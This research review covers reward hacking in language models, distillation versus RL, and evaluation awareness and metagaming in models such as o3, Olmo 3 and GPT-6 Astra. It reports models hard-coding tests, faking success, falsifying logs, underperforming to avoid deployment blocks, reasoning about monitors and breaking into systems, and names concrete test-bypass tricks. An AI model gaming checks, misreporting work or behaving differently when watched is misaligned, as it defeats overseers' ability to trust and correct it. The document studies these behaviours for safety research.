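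The students showed more signs of cheating on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for instance by copying the expected values into the code. The cheating rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The researchers report that the rate rose after SFT as well as after RL, though Qwen3-8B was still at only 3% after SFT and then reached 17% after RL. The judge's agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial, so the large increases are more trustworthy than the small ones.

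The puzzle had taught the models to disable the checker, but their HumanEval hacks were mostly hard-coded answers. The students had copied a particular technique, yet something broader than that technique carried over to new problems. A varied set of tests may therefore reveal something in a distilled model that the original task does not.

Even an accurate measurement of how often a model hacks before RL would not be enough to predict how hacking develops during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) ran RL 325 times on programming problems with two loopholes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It recorded the onset of hacking in each run, defined as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Some models that hacked more often before RL reached onset later than models that had hacked less. Onset also depended on the order of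 the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied by chance between runs of the same recipe. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

The starting rate still matters, but it is one of several influences, and a developer's choice of training recipe can outweigh it. In Countdown-Code, hacking emerged sooner when the SFT data contained more hacks and everything else stayed the same.

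In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues also fitted a simple simulator to ten RL runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight new recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error in the median onset was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the larger model. The small model was a good stand-in for the larger one, but only because the researchers had trained it with RL.

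### Knowing about a hack and using it

A model can also learn about a hack by reading about it, without seeing any demonstrations. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026). They were using open models to reproduce an Anthropic study, which had found that models that learned to hack during RL also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something narrow leads to broad misbehaviour.

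The team used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which gives a model a belief by training it on invented documents that treat the belief as fact. They generated about 70,000 news articles, papers and blog posts describing three ways to pass a test suite without solving the problem: returning an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and adding a configuration file that changes the reported results to "passed". After SDF, the models went through a short round of ordinary SFT on instructions, followed by RL on difficult programming-contest problems where all three hacks worked.

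The documents taught the models a lot but changed their behaviour very little. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the three hacks 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding problems with no hints in the prompt, the trained models hacked extremely rarely, and the original models never did. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find hacking in a model before RL, because knowing about the hacks was a poor predictor of using them.

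RL changed that for some of the models. Olmo 3 7B and 32B each learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither gpt-oss-20b nor gpt-oss-120b did. OpenAI had already trained the gpt-oss models with RL, so they should have learned to hack sooner if earlier RL makes models quicker to hack. But the comparison is not a fair test of that idea either, because the team started from Olmo checkpoints with no post-training and from gpt-oss models that had been through all of OpenAI's post-training, including its safety training.

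The gpt-oss models could also learn the hacks. In separate runs without SDF, the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. After SDF alone, the gpt-oss models probably didn't try the hacks often enough for RL to reinforce them, although Golechha and colleagues do not establish this.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. After SDF and RL, the two runs of Olmo 7B scored 12.8% and 10.0% on a misalignment measure that combined several tests, and those of Olmo 32B scored 6.3% and 5.7%. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which Olmo 7B did in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run without working hacks, which makes its increase harder to interpret. A KL penalty made some models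 less open about hacking in their reasoning, which may have hidden some misalignment.

SDF also raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any RL, an effect Anthropic had not seen. At least some of the wider misalignment therefore came from the documents, so comparing the models before and after the whole procedure would overstate RL's contribution.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the descriptions in the prompt. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in varied hackable coding environments. Both models found hacks unaided. In one environment, gpt-oss-120b found a trick that worked on every problem, which was to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. The researchers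 had thought that no single trick could do this.

In the earlier study, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, had failed to learn three hacks that had been described to it, so that failure was not a fixed property of the model. Yudelson and Ivanov used environments with more kinds of hack and ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. Either difference could explain the different results, as could many smaller differences between the two set-ups.

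The hacking also spread to new environments, but unevenly. The trained models often tried the first exploit they found and then stopped, even where a more persistent search would have succeeded. They scored close to zero on tests of broader misalignment, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training. Yet both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code with SFT. Broad misalignment therefore came from imitation rather than from RL on hackable tasks, the opposite of what is usually expected.

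Yudelson and Ivanov warn that their RL may have been too weak, and that nearly all of their environments involved software engineering. A commenter on their post added that several private attempts to cause emergent misalignment through RL had failed and were never published. If that is right, the published results make the link between hacking in RL and wider misalignment look more reliable than it is.

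### When RL fails to teach hacking

The non-profit research group EleutherAI had more trouble getting its models to hack at all. Its paper *Investigating reward hacking* introduces djinn, a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The exploits range from trivial ones, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, to hard ones, such as changing the inputs from which the checker calculates the expected outputs. Each type has its own vulnerable checker, and a secure checker tests whether a solution really works. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

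The group ran RL on Qwen3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, and tried many variations. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure checkers grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because part of it came from genuine attempts that were faulty but passed incomplete tests.

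Both of these Qwen3 models are distilled, but other results with the same family show that not all distilled models resist learning to hack. *SimHack* recorded hacking in two smaller Qwen3 models, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* presents two environments that induce it in Qwen3-4B: one where the model can overwrite the tests, and a medical conversation where part of the reward is for sycophancy. The exploits in djinn are harder to work out than overwriting a test file, which may be why the models found them so rarely during RL.

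EleutherAI then used SFT to train several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without such a request, gpt-oss-20b still hacked about 25% of the time and Qwen3-32B less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen3 family is slow to pick up a general tendency to hack, which would also explain why the smaller Qwen3 models learned slowly under RL.

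The 25% and the 5% both come from RL-trained models, since Qwen3-32B, unlike the smaller Qwen3 models, had RL too. They therefore don't compare an RL-trained model with a distilled one. The two models come from different companies and differ in architecture, data and probably the amount of RL. If anything, the gap shows how much two RL-trained models can differ, which makes it risky to attribute any single difference between a distilled and an RL-trained model to RL.

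The experiment shows that SFT alone can make a model hack in ways it was never shown. None of the 13 exploit types in the test appeared in the training data, and gpt-oss-20b used them without being asked.

### Learning to hack by imitation

In the best-known work of this kind, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used SFT to train models on short conversations in which the assistant exploits the way its work will be graded. The tasks were harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and many had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, the trained models also hacked on tasks they hadn't seen, including more realistic ones and ones where the hack was more serious. Some, but not all, of the models became misaligned in other ways.

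In Countdown-Code, by contrast, SFT left the hacking rate near zero. The results probably differ because hacks made up 1.2% of the data in Countdown-Code and most of it in *School of Reward Hacks*. Whether a distilled model hacks therefore depends heavily on how often its teacher did and on what the developer filtered out.

The closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of hacking learned through RL and through SFT is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which examines two models that hack unit tests. The first, from the o3-mini family of reasoning models, learned to hack during RL because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training it hacked about 80% of the time. The second is GPT-4o after SFT on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that modify, skip or hard-code the tests. The control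 for the first is the same o3-mini model trained with a stricter grader, and it hardly ever tried to hack. The control for the second is GPT-4o fine-tuned on answers without hacks.

On the main test of misalignment, which looks for malicious, illegal or unethical answers to 44 questions, all four models scored 0%. The researchers then tried three tests of subtler misconduct:

| Test | RL-trained o3-mini, compared with its control | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, compared with its control |
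|---|---|---|
| Confidently answering questions that need tools the model doesn't have | More often | More often |
| Removing safety oversight in order to meet an objective | More often | More often |
| Inventing facts about events after its training data ends | No increase | More often |

A researcher who had studied only the fine-tuned model would have drawn the right conclusion about the RL-trained one on the first two tests and the wrong conclusion on the third. These results are encouraging for the use of imitation-trained models, but they come from only one pair of models, which differ in more than how they learned to hack. For example, o3-mini writes a long chain of thought before answering, and GPT-4o does not. It is also easier for two models to agree on the direction of an effect than on its size.

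Wang and colleagues report one difference between the two kinds of training. In separate experiments, they trained models to give bad advice and insecure code, some with SFT and others with RL. Under RL, models without safety training became much more misaligned than models that had it, whereas safety training made no clear difference under SFT. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in RL because the model learns from its own answers. A safeguard that limits misalignment under RL could therefore look useless in an experiment with SFT.

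A student model can learn to hack from a teacher's outputs even when those outputs contain no hacks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B, tuned to make it cheat at chess. The model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering, for example by overwriting the board. The teacher attempted this in every game. The researchers then had the teacher write sequences of numbers and trained a copy of the original model on 100,000 of them. This student cheated in 58.3% of its games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students whose teachers had no added pattern, or a random one, cheated in at most 7.3%.

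In Countdown-Code, by contrast, removing the hacks from the data was enough to prevent hacking. Its teacher cheated in about one trace in a hundred, while the chess teacher cheated whenever it could. The chess student also started as the same model as its teacher, and it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than text alone. Dubiński and colleagues note that, in earlier work on this effect, a preference for owls passed only between models with a common base. The R1-Distill models learned from plain text and have different bases from DeepSeek-R1, so they are probably less likely to pick up traits this way.

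Hacking may develop differently under SFT than under RL. In a follow-up to djinn, EleutherAI used SFT on exploits in place of RL, partly because it allowed many more experiments and gave a smoother learning curve. During training, gpt-oss-20b's exploit rate on new types of exploit rose from about 0.03% to 61%. At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model had apparently written these exploits by accident while trying to solve the problem. At a later checkpoint, the reasoning for only 32 of 192 successful exploits lacked such words.

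A model trained with RL might well go through the same stages, since a grader rewards an accidental hack as much as a deliberate one. But in SFT researchers choose the exploits in advance, whereas in RL the model may find some that nobody is looking for. EleutherAI says its method for predicting hacks still needs testing in real RL runs for this reason.

### Gaming without training on the task

All the models discussed so far were trained on hackable tasks, examples of hacks, or the output of a teacher model that hacked. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested models that had no training on the task. They made text versions of a set of small grid worlds designed in 2017 to test the safety of RL agents. Several of these worlds have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward for what the designers wanted.

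In a world named Absent Supervisor, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want it to avoid the shortcut either way. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 of hidden reward. In another world, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can tamper with its view so that they all appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points of observed reward and 3.4 of hidden reward there. GPT-4.1-mini showed similar gaps in both worlds, while two versions of Qwen3-235B had a gap in the first and a small one or none in the second.

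It's debatable how much of this is specification gaming. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, but no goal or rules, so nothing in them indicated that the shortcut was unwanted. In a third world, where the agent should complete laps of a track, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile. It earned only 9.4 points of observed reward, while the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B earned 24.1 by doing laps, so GPT-5-mini's behaviour is closer to bad play than to a hack. Adding the goal of completing laps to the prompt raised the hidden reward of Qwen3-235B's Instruct version from −9 to 22.

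More importantly, these models had probably all been through RL on other tasks. Çağatan and Zhao say they can't isolate the effect of RL because the recipes for such models typically include RL on code and maths. The results are evidence that a model can game a task it never trained on, but they don't show whether a model without any RL would do the same.

Çağatan and Zhao ran RL on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. None showed a gap between observed and hidden reward before RL, but afterwards the gap was large in some worlds. In the track world, the 7B and 14B models reached about 22 points of observed reward and stayed near zero on hidden reward, because they had learned to step back and forth over the same tile. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves did not fix this.

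The researchers conclude that RL produced the gap, which is true of these runs. But the models had scored close to the minimum in every world before RL, and a model that can barely play a game has little chance of exploiting it. RL taught them to play and to exploit at the same time. A distilled model that could already play well, with no RL of its own, would be a better starting point for separating the two effects.

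Another way to deal with the problem is to use older models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because they date from before RL with automatically checked answers became standard, so any hacking should come from the study's own RL. But such models may not hack at all. In Countdown-Code, Llama-3.2-3B did not learn to hack under RL alone. It did so only after copying traces from o4-mini, which reintroduced the influence of another model's RL.

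## Reasoning about tests and graders

The Countdown-Code prompt states exactly what earns a reward. Most training tasks and safety tests don't, but some models speculate about how they will be graded. This matters for safety because a model that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes the test misleading. If such speculation appeared only in models trained directly with RL, researchers couldn't study it in distilled models.

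Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a language model and that developers test it. Evaluation awareness is narrower and means the model recognises that it may be in a test right now. Researchers call this awareness verbalized when the model writes it in its chain of thought. Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

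Suppose a prompt asks for the leap-year function and mentions no tests. A model that knows which company trained it has some situational awareness, however it responds to the prompt. If the model writes "this looks like a benchmark problem", it is verbalizing evaluation awareness. If it writes "the hidden tests probably include 1900", it is metagaming, even if it never considers whether the request comes from a researcher or a customer. If the prompt had listed the tests, reasoning about them would not count as metagaming, because they would be part of the scenario.

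OpenAI adopted the broader term "metagaming" in a March 2026 study with Apollo Research because it was often hard to tell what a model believed about its situation. In one transcript, the model speculated about how its answer would be scored and referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". A model that metagames can also be wrong about what will score well. For instance, it may recognise a safety test but conclude that obeying a dangerous instruction will earn a high score.

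### Metagaming during o3's training

The study followed o3 through part of its capability training, an RL stage that came before any safety training. The researchers ran checkpoints on alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and deliberate underperformance. The share of answers in which the model verbalized that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Practice on similar tests can't explain the increase, because this stage included no alignment tasks.

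Metagaming also rose on capability tests, which consisted of hard engineering problems, although the model did not mention alignment tests there at any checkpoint. The model had started to reason more about whatever might judge its work, rather than simply labelling every prompt an alignment test.

In the study's Log Falsification test, the model has a goal to pursue and may falsify records to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily in this test during RL, while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. This is evidence against the explanation that metagaming rises because RL lengthens the chain of thought and so leaves more room for every kind of remark. The researchers also asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, and its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. RL seems to have changed how readily the model mentioned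 tests more than its ability to recognise them.

The increase also depended on the model's incentives. In another test, the model answers quiz questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose. In a comparison version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Both prompts state that the model is being evaluated. Across many measures of evaluation awareness, OpenAI found a significant increase during RL only when high scores blocked deployment, so a researcher using only the other version would have missed it. The model also did almost no metagaming on very simple coding problems, so an easy test set could miss the effect too.

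Some of the metagaming was hard to recognise. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. The researchers needed extensive manual review to find these terms. A distilled model could copy such vocabulary from its teacher, and a search for words like "test" and "grader" would not find it.

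The observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout this period. Metagaming can therefore become common while successful cheating stays rare. A likely reason is that working out what a grader will check also helps with honest work, so training can reward the habit even when no exploit is available.

These results fit the amplification version of the claim. They are weaker evidence about the origin version, because the model already verbalized awareness in 2% of answers at the start and the study had no comparison model trained by imitation.

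### What later training changed

Before release, o3 went through further training, including safety training. OpenAI compared the released model with a checkpoint from late in the capability training:

| Alignment test | Metagaming, before and after later training | Misaligned actions, before and after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not stated |
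| Quiz that rewards failing | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The apparent success on Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake and no longer need to guess what the grader rewards, or it may still make the same guesses without writing them down. Either would lead to less metagaming in the text and fewer falsified logs, so these figures can't distinguish between them. Later experiments on o3 checkpoints were more informative because they changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

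The other two tests show that the later training did not remove metagaming in general. In the impossible coding task, which tests whether the model will falsely claim to have finished, metagaming hardly changed. In the quiz, it more than doubled, and deliberate underperformance also increased. OpenAI suggests that a model could get through safety training by revising its guess about what the grader rewards, without adopting the values the training is meant to teach.

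A low rate of metagaming in a released model is therefore weak evidence about what RL did to that model. Someone who tested only the final o3 on Log Falsification would have seen almost no metagaming and might have concluded that RL does not encourage it.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. These figures come from different models, so they are not comparable, and they include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

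### The dispute over the transcripts

A published critique of the study argues that metagaming is not really a property of the model, because whether grading lies "outside the scenario" depends on what the prompt's writer had in mind, which the model can't see. Two people could write the same coding prompt, one hoping the model will ignore the grading and the other expecting it to work out what a good answer must satisfy. The same chain of thought would be metagaming in the first case and ordinary diligence in the second. A model that tries to work out which one the writer wants is already reasoning outside the scenario, so it can't avoid metagaming by being careful.

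The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late o3 checkpoint answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves. The prompt reproduces an unrelated benchmark question and asks whether that text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model tries to remember which dataset the question comes from and what its authors meant. The critic also found the question ambiguous, and settled on an answer by looking up the dataset's paper. On this reading, the model was doing what a careful person would do with a badly worded question. Such reasoning was also a natural response to a prompt about the purpose of a text.

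One of the study's authors replied that the concept is loose and needs a better definition, but that other transcripts are much clearer. In one, the instructions forbid the model from using code for intermediate calculations. The model considers using it anyway, reasons that a monitor might notice, and decides to comply. Nothing in the task mentions a monitor. The author said the disputed transcript was included to show how hard it can be to label such reasoning as aligned or misaligned, and agreed that the study should have made this clearer. The author also pointed out that the study describes metagaming as not harmful in itself.

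The critique makes any single metagaming rate risky to interpret, because some of what the judge counts may be sensible interpretation of an unclear prompt. Comparisons between checkpoints are less affected. If the judge mistakes careful reading for metagaming, it probably does so at every checkpoint, so an increase still means that the model's reasoning changed. The increase from 2% to 20.6% is also less affected, because it concerns explicit remarks about alignment tests, which can be identified without deciding where the scenario ends. The critique applies most strongly to attempts to infer a motive from a transcript. The author largely agreed on this point, having written elsewhere that one chain of thought often fits several incompatible accounts of why the model acted.

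### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The o3 study covers RL but not imitation, while Olmo 3's public checkpoints make it possible to measure the effects of both. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, had already found that Olmo 3.1 32B Think verbalized evaluation awareness almost twice as often as Olmo 3 32B Think. The two models share a base model and SFT, DPO and RL data, but the newer one had about three more weeks of RL, which suggests that the extra RL contributed to the increase.

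In June 2026, other researchers used the same method to trace the behaviour throughout the model's training. They took 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, covering harmful requests, attempts to get around safeguards, and tasks for misusing an AI agent. They sampled eight answers to each prompt, or 3,552 per checkpoint. A language model read each chain of thought and counted it if it contained a passage about whether the model was being evaluated.

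Verbalized awareness was rare during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Even at the last of five checkpoints, it appeared in only about 1.2% of chains of thought. By then, 68% of answers followed the chain-of-thought format, up from none at the start, so a lack of reasoning does not fully explain the low rate.

The rate was much higher throughout SFT, despite a slight decline, and fell sharply after DPO. During RL it rose again, to about 1.5 times its starting level on average across the five benchmarks. On Fortress, which has the most realistic prompts, it reached 2 to 2.5 times its starting level, though such remarks were also least common there.

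The SFT data explain most of the first increase. The researchers used the same judge to check the example answers for 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data. DeepSeek-R1 had written the SFT answers, and 21% of them verbalized evaluation awareness. The model learned to make these remarks along with the rest of R1's reasoning. The SFT checkpoint had not been trained with RL, so this contradicts the exclusivity version of the claim. The origin version could still be true because R1 was trained with RL, but the Olmo data can't show whether R1 acquired the behaviour from that training.

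The effect of SFT was also much easier to see here than in Countdown-Code, where only 1.2% of the traces contained a hack.

The drop after DPO is harder to explain. Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answers, and 8% of them verbalized awareness. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected answers, with a rate of 1.6%. The researchers suggest that the rate fell because 8% is well below the 21% in the SFT data. But as a commenter pointed out, DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. In a simplified model where answers differ only in whether they verbalize awareness, the first update changes the log-odds of doing so in proportion to:

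share of preferred answers − share of rejected answers = 8% − 1.6% = 6.4 percentage points

The difference is positive, so DPO should have made the remarks more common. It may have reduced them indirectly, since real answers differ in many other ways and DPO strengthens the preferred answer as a whole. For example, it might have moved the model towards reasoning with fewer asides of any kind. Whatever the cause, counting remarks in the training data would have given the wrong prediction for this stage.

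The increase during RL can't come from copying, because the model was learning from its own answers and their scores. The answers from this stage are not public, so it isn't clear what the reward favoured. RL also started from a model that had already learned the remarks from R1, so the experiment only shows RL amplifying a copied habit. If awareness also rose in the Olmo RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, that would show RL can increase it without the copied remarks.

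Some of the remarks may not express evaluation awareness in the sense that worries safety researchers, which is the belief that the developers are running a test with nothing real at stake. In one remark, the model wonders whether "someone is joking or testing the AI" and decides to refuse either way. It is reasonable to suspect that a user making a harmful request is probing for weaknesses, but a judge can easily count that suspicion as evaluation awareness too.

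### Different prompts and the model's internal activity

Verbalized awareness was much rarer when researchers used prompts that don't ask for anything harmful. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested six open models on 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, with three answers to each. Their judge gave each answer a score from 0 to 3 and had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The table shows how the two sets of results for Olmo 3 compare:

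| After | Safety prompts, 32B model | MASK prompts, 7B model | MASK prompts, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | Much higher | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | Sharp fall | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| RL | About 1.5 times the level at the start of RL | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The MASK columns give the share of answers that scored above 0. Both sets of results show an increase after SFT and another after RL. For the 32B model, the figure rises by a factor of about 1.6 on MASK from DPO to the end of RL, close to the factor of 1.5 on the safety prompts. The drop after DPO is less consistent, since on MASK it appears in the 7B model but not in the 32B model.

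Almost all of the increases on MASK during post-training came from answers scored 1, which means a weak or ambiguous sign of awareness. The share of the 32B model's answers that showed explicit awareness or a strategic response to it fell from 0.53% before post-training to 0.13% (about four answers in 3,000) at the end.

The six models also include a distilled model and an RL-trained one from the same family. The distilled Qwen3-8B scored above 0 on 5.4% of its answers and the RL-trained Qwen3-32B on 5.3%, so a researcher who used Qwen3-8B to estimate how often Qwen3-32B makes such remarks would have been off by only 0.1 percentage points. This doesn't mean that RL has no effect, because the models differ in size and the larger one may have been among the smaller one's teachers.

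Heidari and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness in the models' internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". For each layer of the model, they averaged the differences in activity between paired prompts to get a direction. They then measured how far other prompts lay along that direction, to see whether it separated benchmark questions from real conversations.

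The separation score is the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark prompt looks more evaluation-like than a randomly chosen conversation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But the two sets of prompts also differ in style and subject, so the score may partly reflect those differences.

In Olmo 3, the separation was already present in the base model and improved after SFT. The direction hardly changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, where 1 means identical. For this signal, a distilled checkpoint would be an excellent stand-in for the RL-trained model. The direction's stability also fits the finding that o3 mentioned tests more often without becoming much better at recognising them.

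However, the internal evaluation signal barely predicted whether a model would mention testing, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. Adding the evaluation-like direction to a model's activations did make such remarks more common, and this effect grew with each successive training stage across the Olmo checkpoints. Later training therefore seems to have strengthened the direction's influence on the text, even though the direction itself was stable after SFT.

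### Whether verbalized awareness changes behaviour

Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that between 3% and 6% of answers verbalized evaluation awareness, and that these answers refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. If the awareness caused the extra refusals, a benchmark would overstate how often the model refuses by:

share of answers with awareness × difference in refusal rate

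Even at the top of both ranges, the effect on these models' overall scores was small, about 1.1 points (6% × 18 points), but it would grow as awareness became more common.

The difference in refusals could also arise without awareness having any effect. An obviously harmful prompt is more likely to draw both a refusal and a remark about being tested. The June study of Olmo 3 dealt with this by comparing answers to the same question, using Fortress questions where some answers mentioned a test and others didn't. Its results for each stage were:

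- **Pretraining:** no comparison of refusals, and very few remarks to compare.
- **SFT:** no clear trend. The difference in refusals varied a lot between checkpoints.
- **DPO:** no trend to measure, because only one checkpoint is public.
- **RL:** the difference seemed to grow overall, but with large swings between checkpoints.

There is good evidence that SFT taught Olmo 3 to write about being tested, but only weak evidence that RL made those thoughts affect refusals more. If the RL result is confirmed, it would be a reason for caution with distilled models, because a student could mention tests as often as an RL-trained model does but act differently afterwards.

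OpenAI reports that awareness had a causal influence on how often the released o3 model misbehaved in alignment tests. As metagaming increased during capability training, however, misaligned actions became more common or stayed at a similarly high rate in many of the tests.

One of these tests asks the model to complete a private survey that will help decide what it can do in a later deployment. The model then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. During RL, the model reasoned more and more about who might compare the two versions and what would earn a reward. But it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

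Thinking about a grader leads to good behaviour only if the model believes the grader rewards good behaviour. In some transcripts from capability training, the model persuaded itself that the developers actually wanted the misaligned action. The researchers also added an "evaluation versus deployment" direction to o3's internal activations, which sometimes improved its behaviour and sometimes worsened it. They concluded that this distinction was probably not the one that mattered for the model's behaviour.

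### Current models

The newest models verbalize awareness of being evaluated often enough to undermine safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra verbalized this awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%.

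GPT-6 Astra also behaved much better in one of Apollo's tests, falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, partly because the model showed high awareness of being tested and partly because Apollo had only three days to test it. By the formula above, if a model verbalized awareness in half of its answers and refused 18 points more often in those answers, a benchmark would overstate its refusal rate by 9 points.

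OpenAI now also measures oversight gaming, in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model that notices hidden tests and then solves the problem properly would be metagaming but not oversight gaming. The card reports that metagaming increased slightly during GPT-6 Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets. Metagaming also increased in o3, but the card doesn't separate the effects of imitation and RL.

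OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and the level of challenge to rise, and so takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is falling behind. The increase in awareness does not by itself show how misleading these scores are. If awareness reliably improved behaviour, the scores would make GPT-6.2 Astra look better than it is. But awareness did not reliably improve o3's behaviour, so GPT-6.2 Astra may also have noticed more tests without acting differently in them.

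## Behaviour that follows beliefs about the grader

Counting a model's remarks about its grader can't show whether it works for the grader or for the people it is meant to serve, because a model can make such remarks without acting on them, or act on a guess about the grader that it never writes down. An experiment has to change what the model believes about the grader and check whether its behaviour changes too. This matters for distilled models because critics can accept that a student copies its teacher's remarks about grading but still doubt that the student's behaviour depends on them.

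### Why an honest model and a reward-seeker look alike

Reward-seeking is behaviour guided by beliefs about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" broadly, for anything that scores or monitors the model in training, testing or deployment. In one example, a user asked a late checkpoint of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

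Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of every combination:

| | No reward hacking | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward-seeking** | A model solves a coding task as intended and never thinks about its score | A program in a boat-racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race |
| **Reward-seeking** | A model could hard-code the test answers, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly | A model could hard-code the test answers, decides that this will score higher, and does it |

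A model that solves the task only because it expects to be caught otherwise is hard to detect, since it does what its developers want. Suppose the grader for the leap-year task checks every year from 1600 to 2400. An honest model writes the full rule because the user needs it, while a reward-seeker writes it because it expects nothing less to pass. Both submit the same function and get the same reward, so RL doesn't favour either. Adding more kinds of task doesn't help if the reward-seeker predicts the grader correctly on each one. Training penalises the reward-seeker only when it guesses wrong, which may teach it to guess better.

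The two models behave differently when the grader is absent, flawed or rewards something the developers didn't want. Meinke blames this for an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although training had presumably never rewarded a break-in. This is one interpretation, and no controlled test supports it yet.

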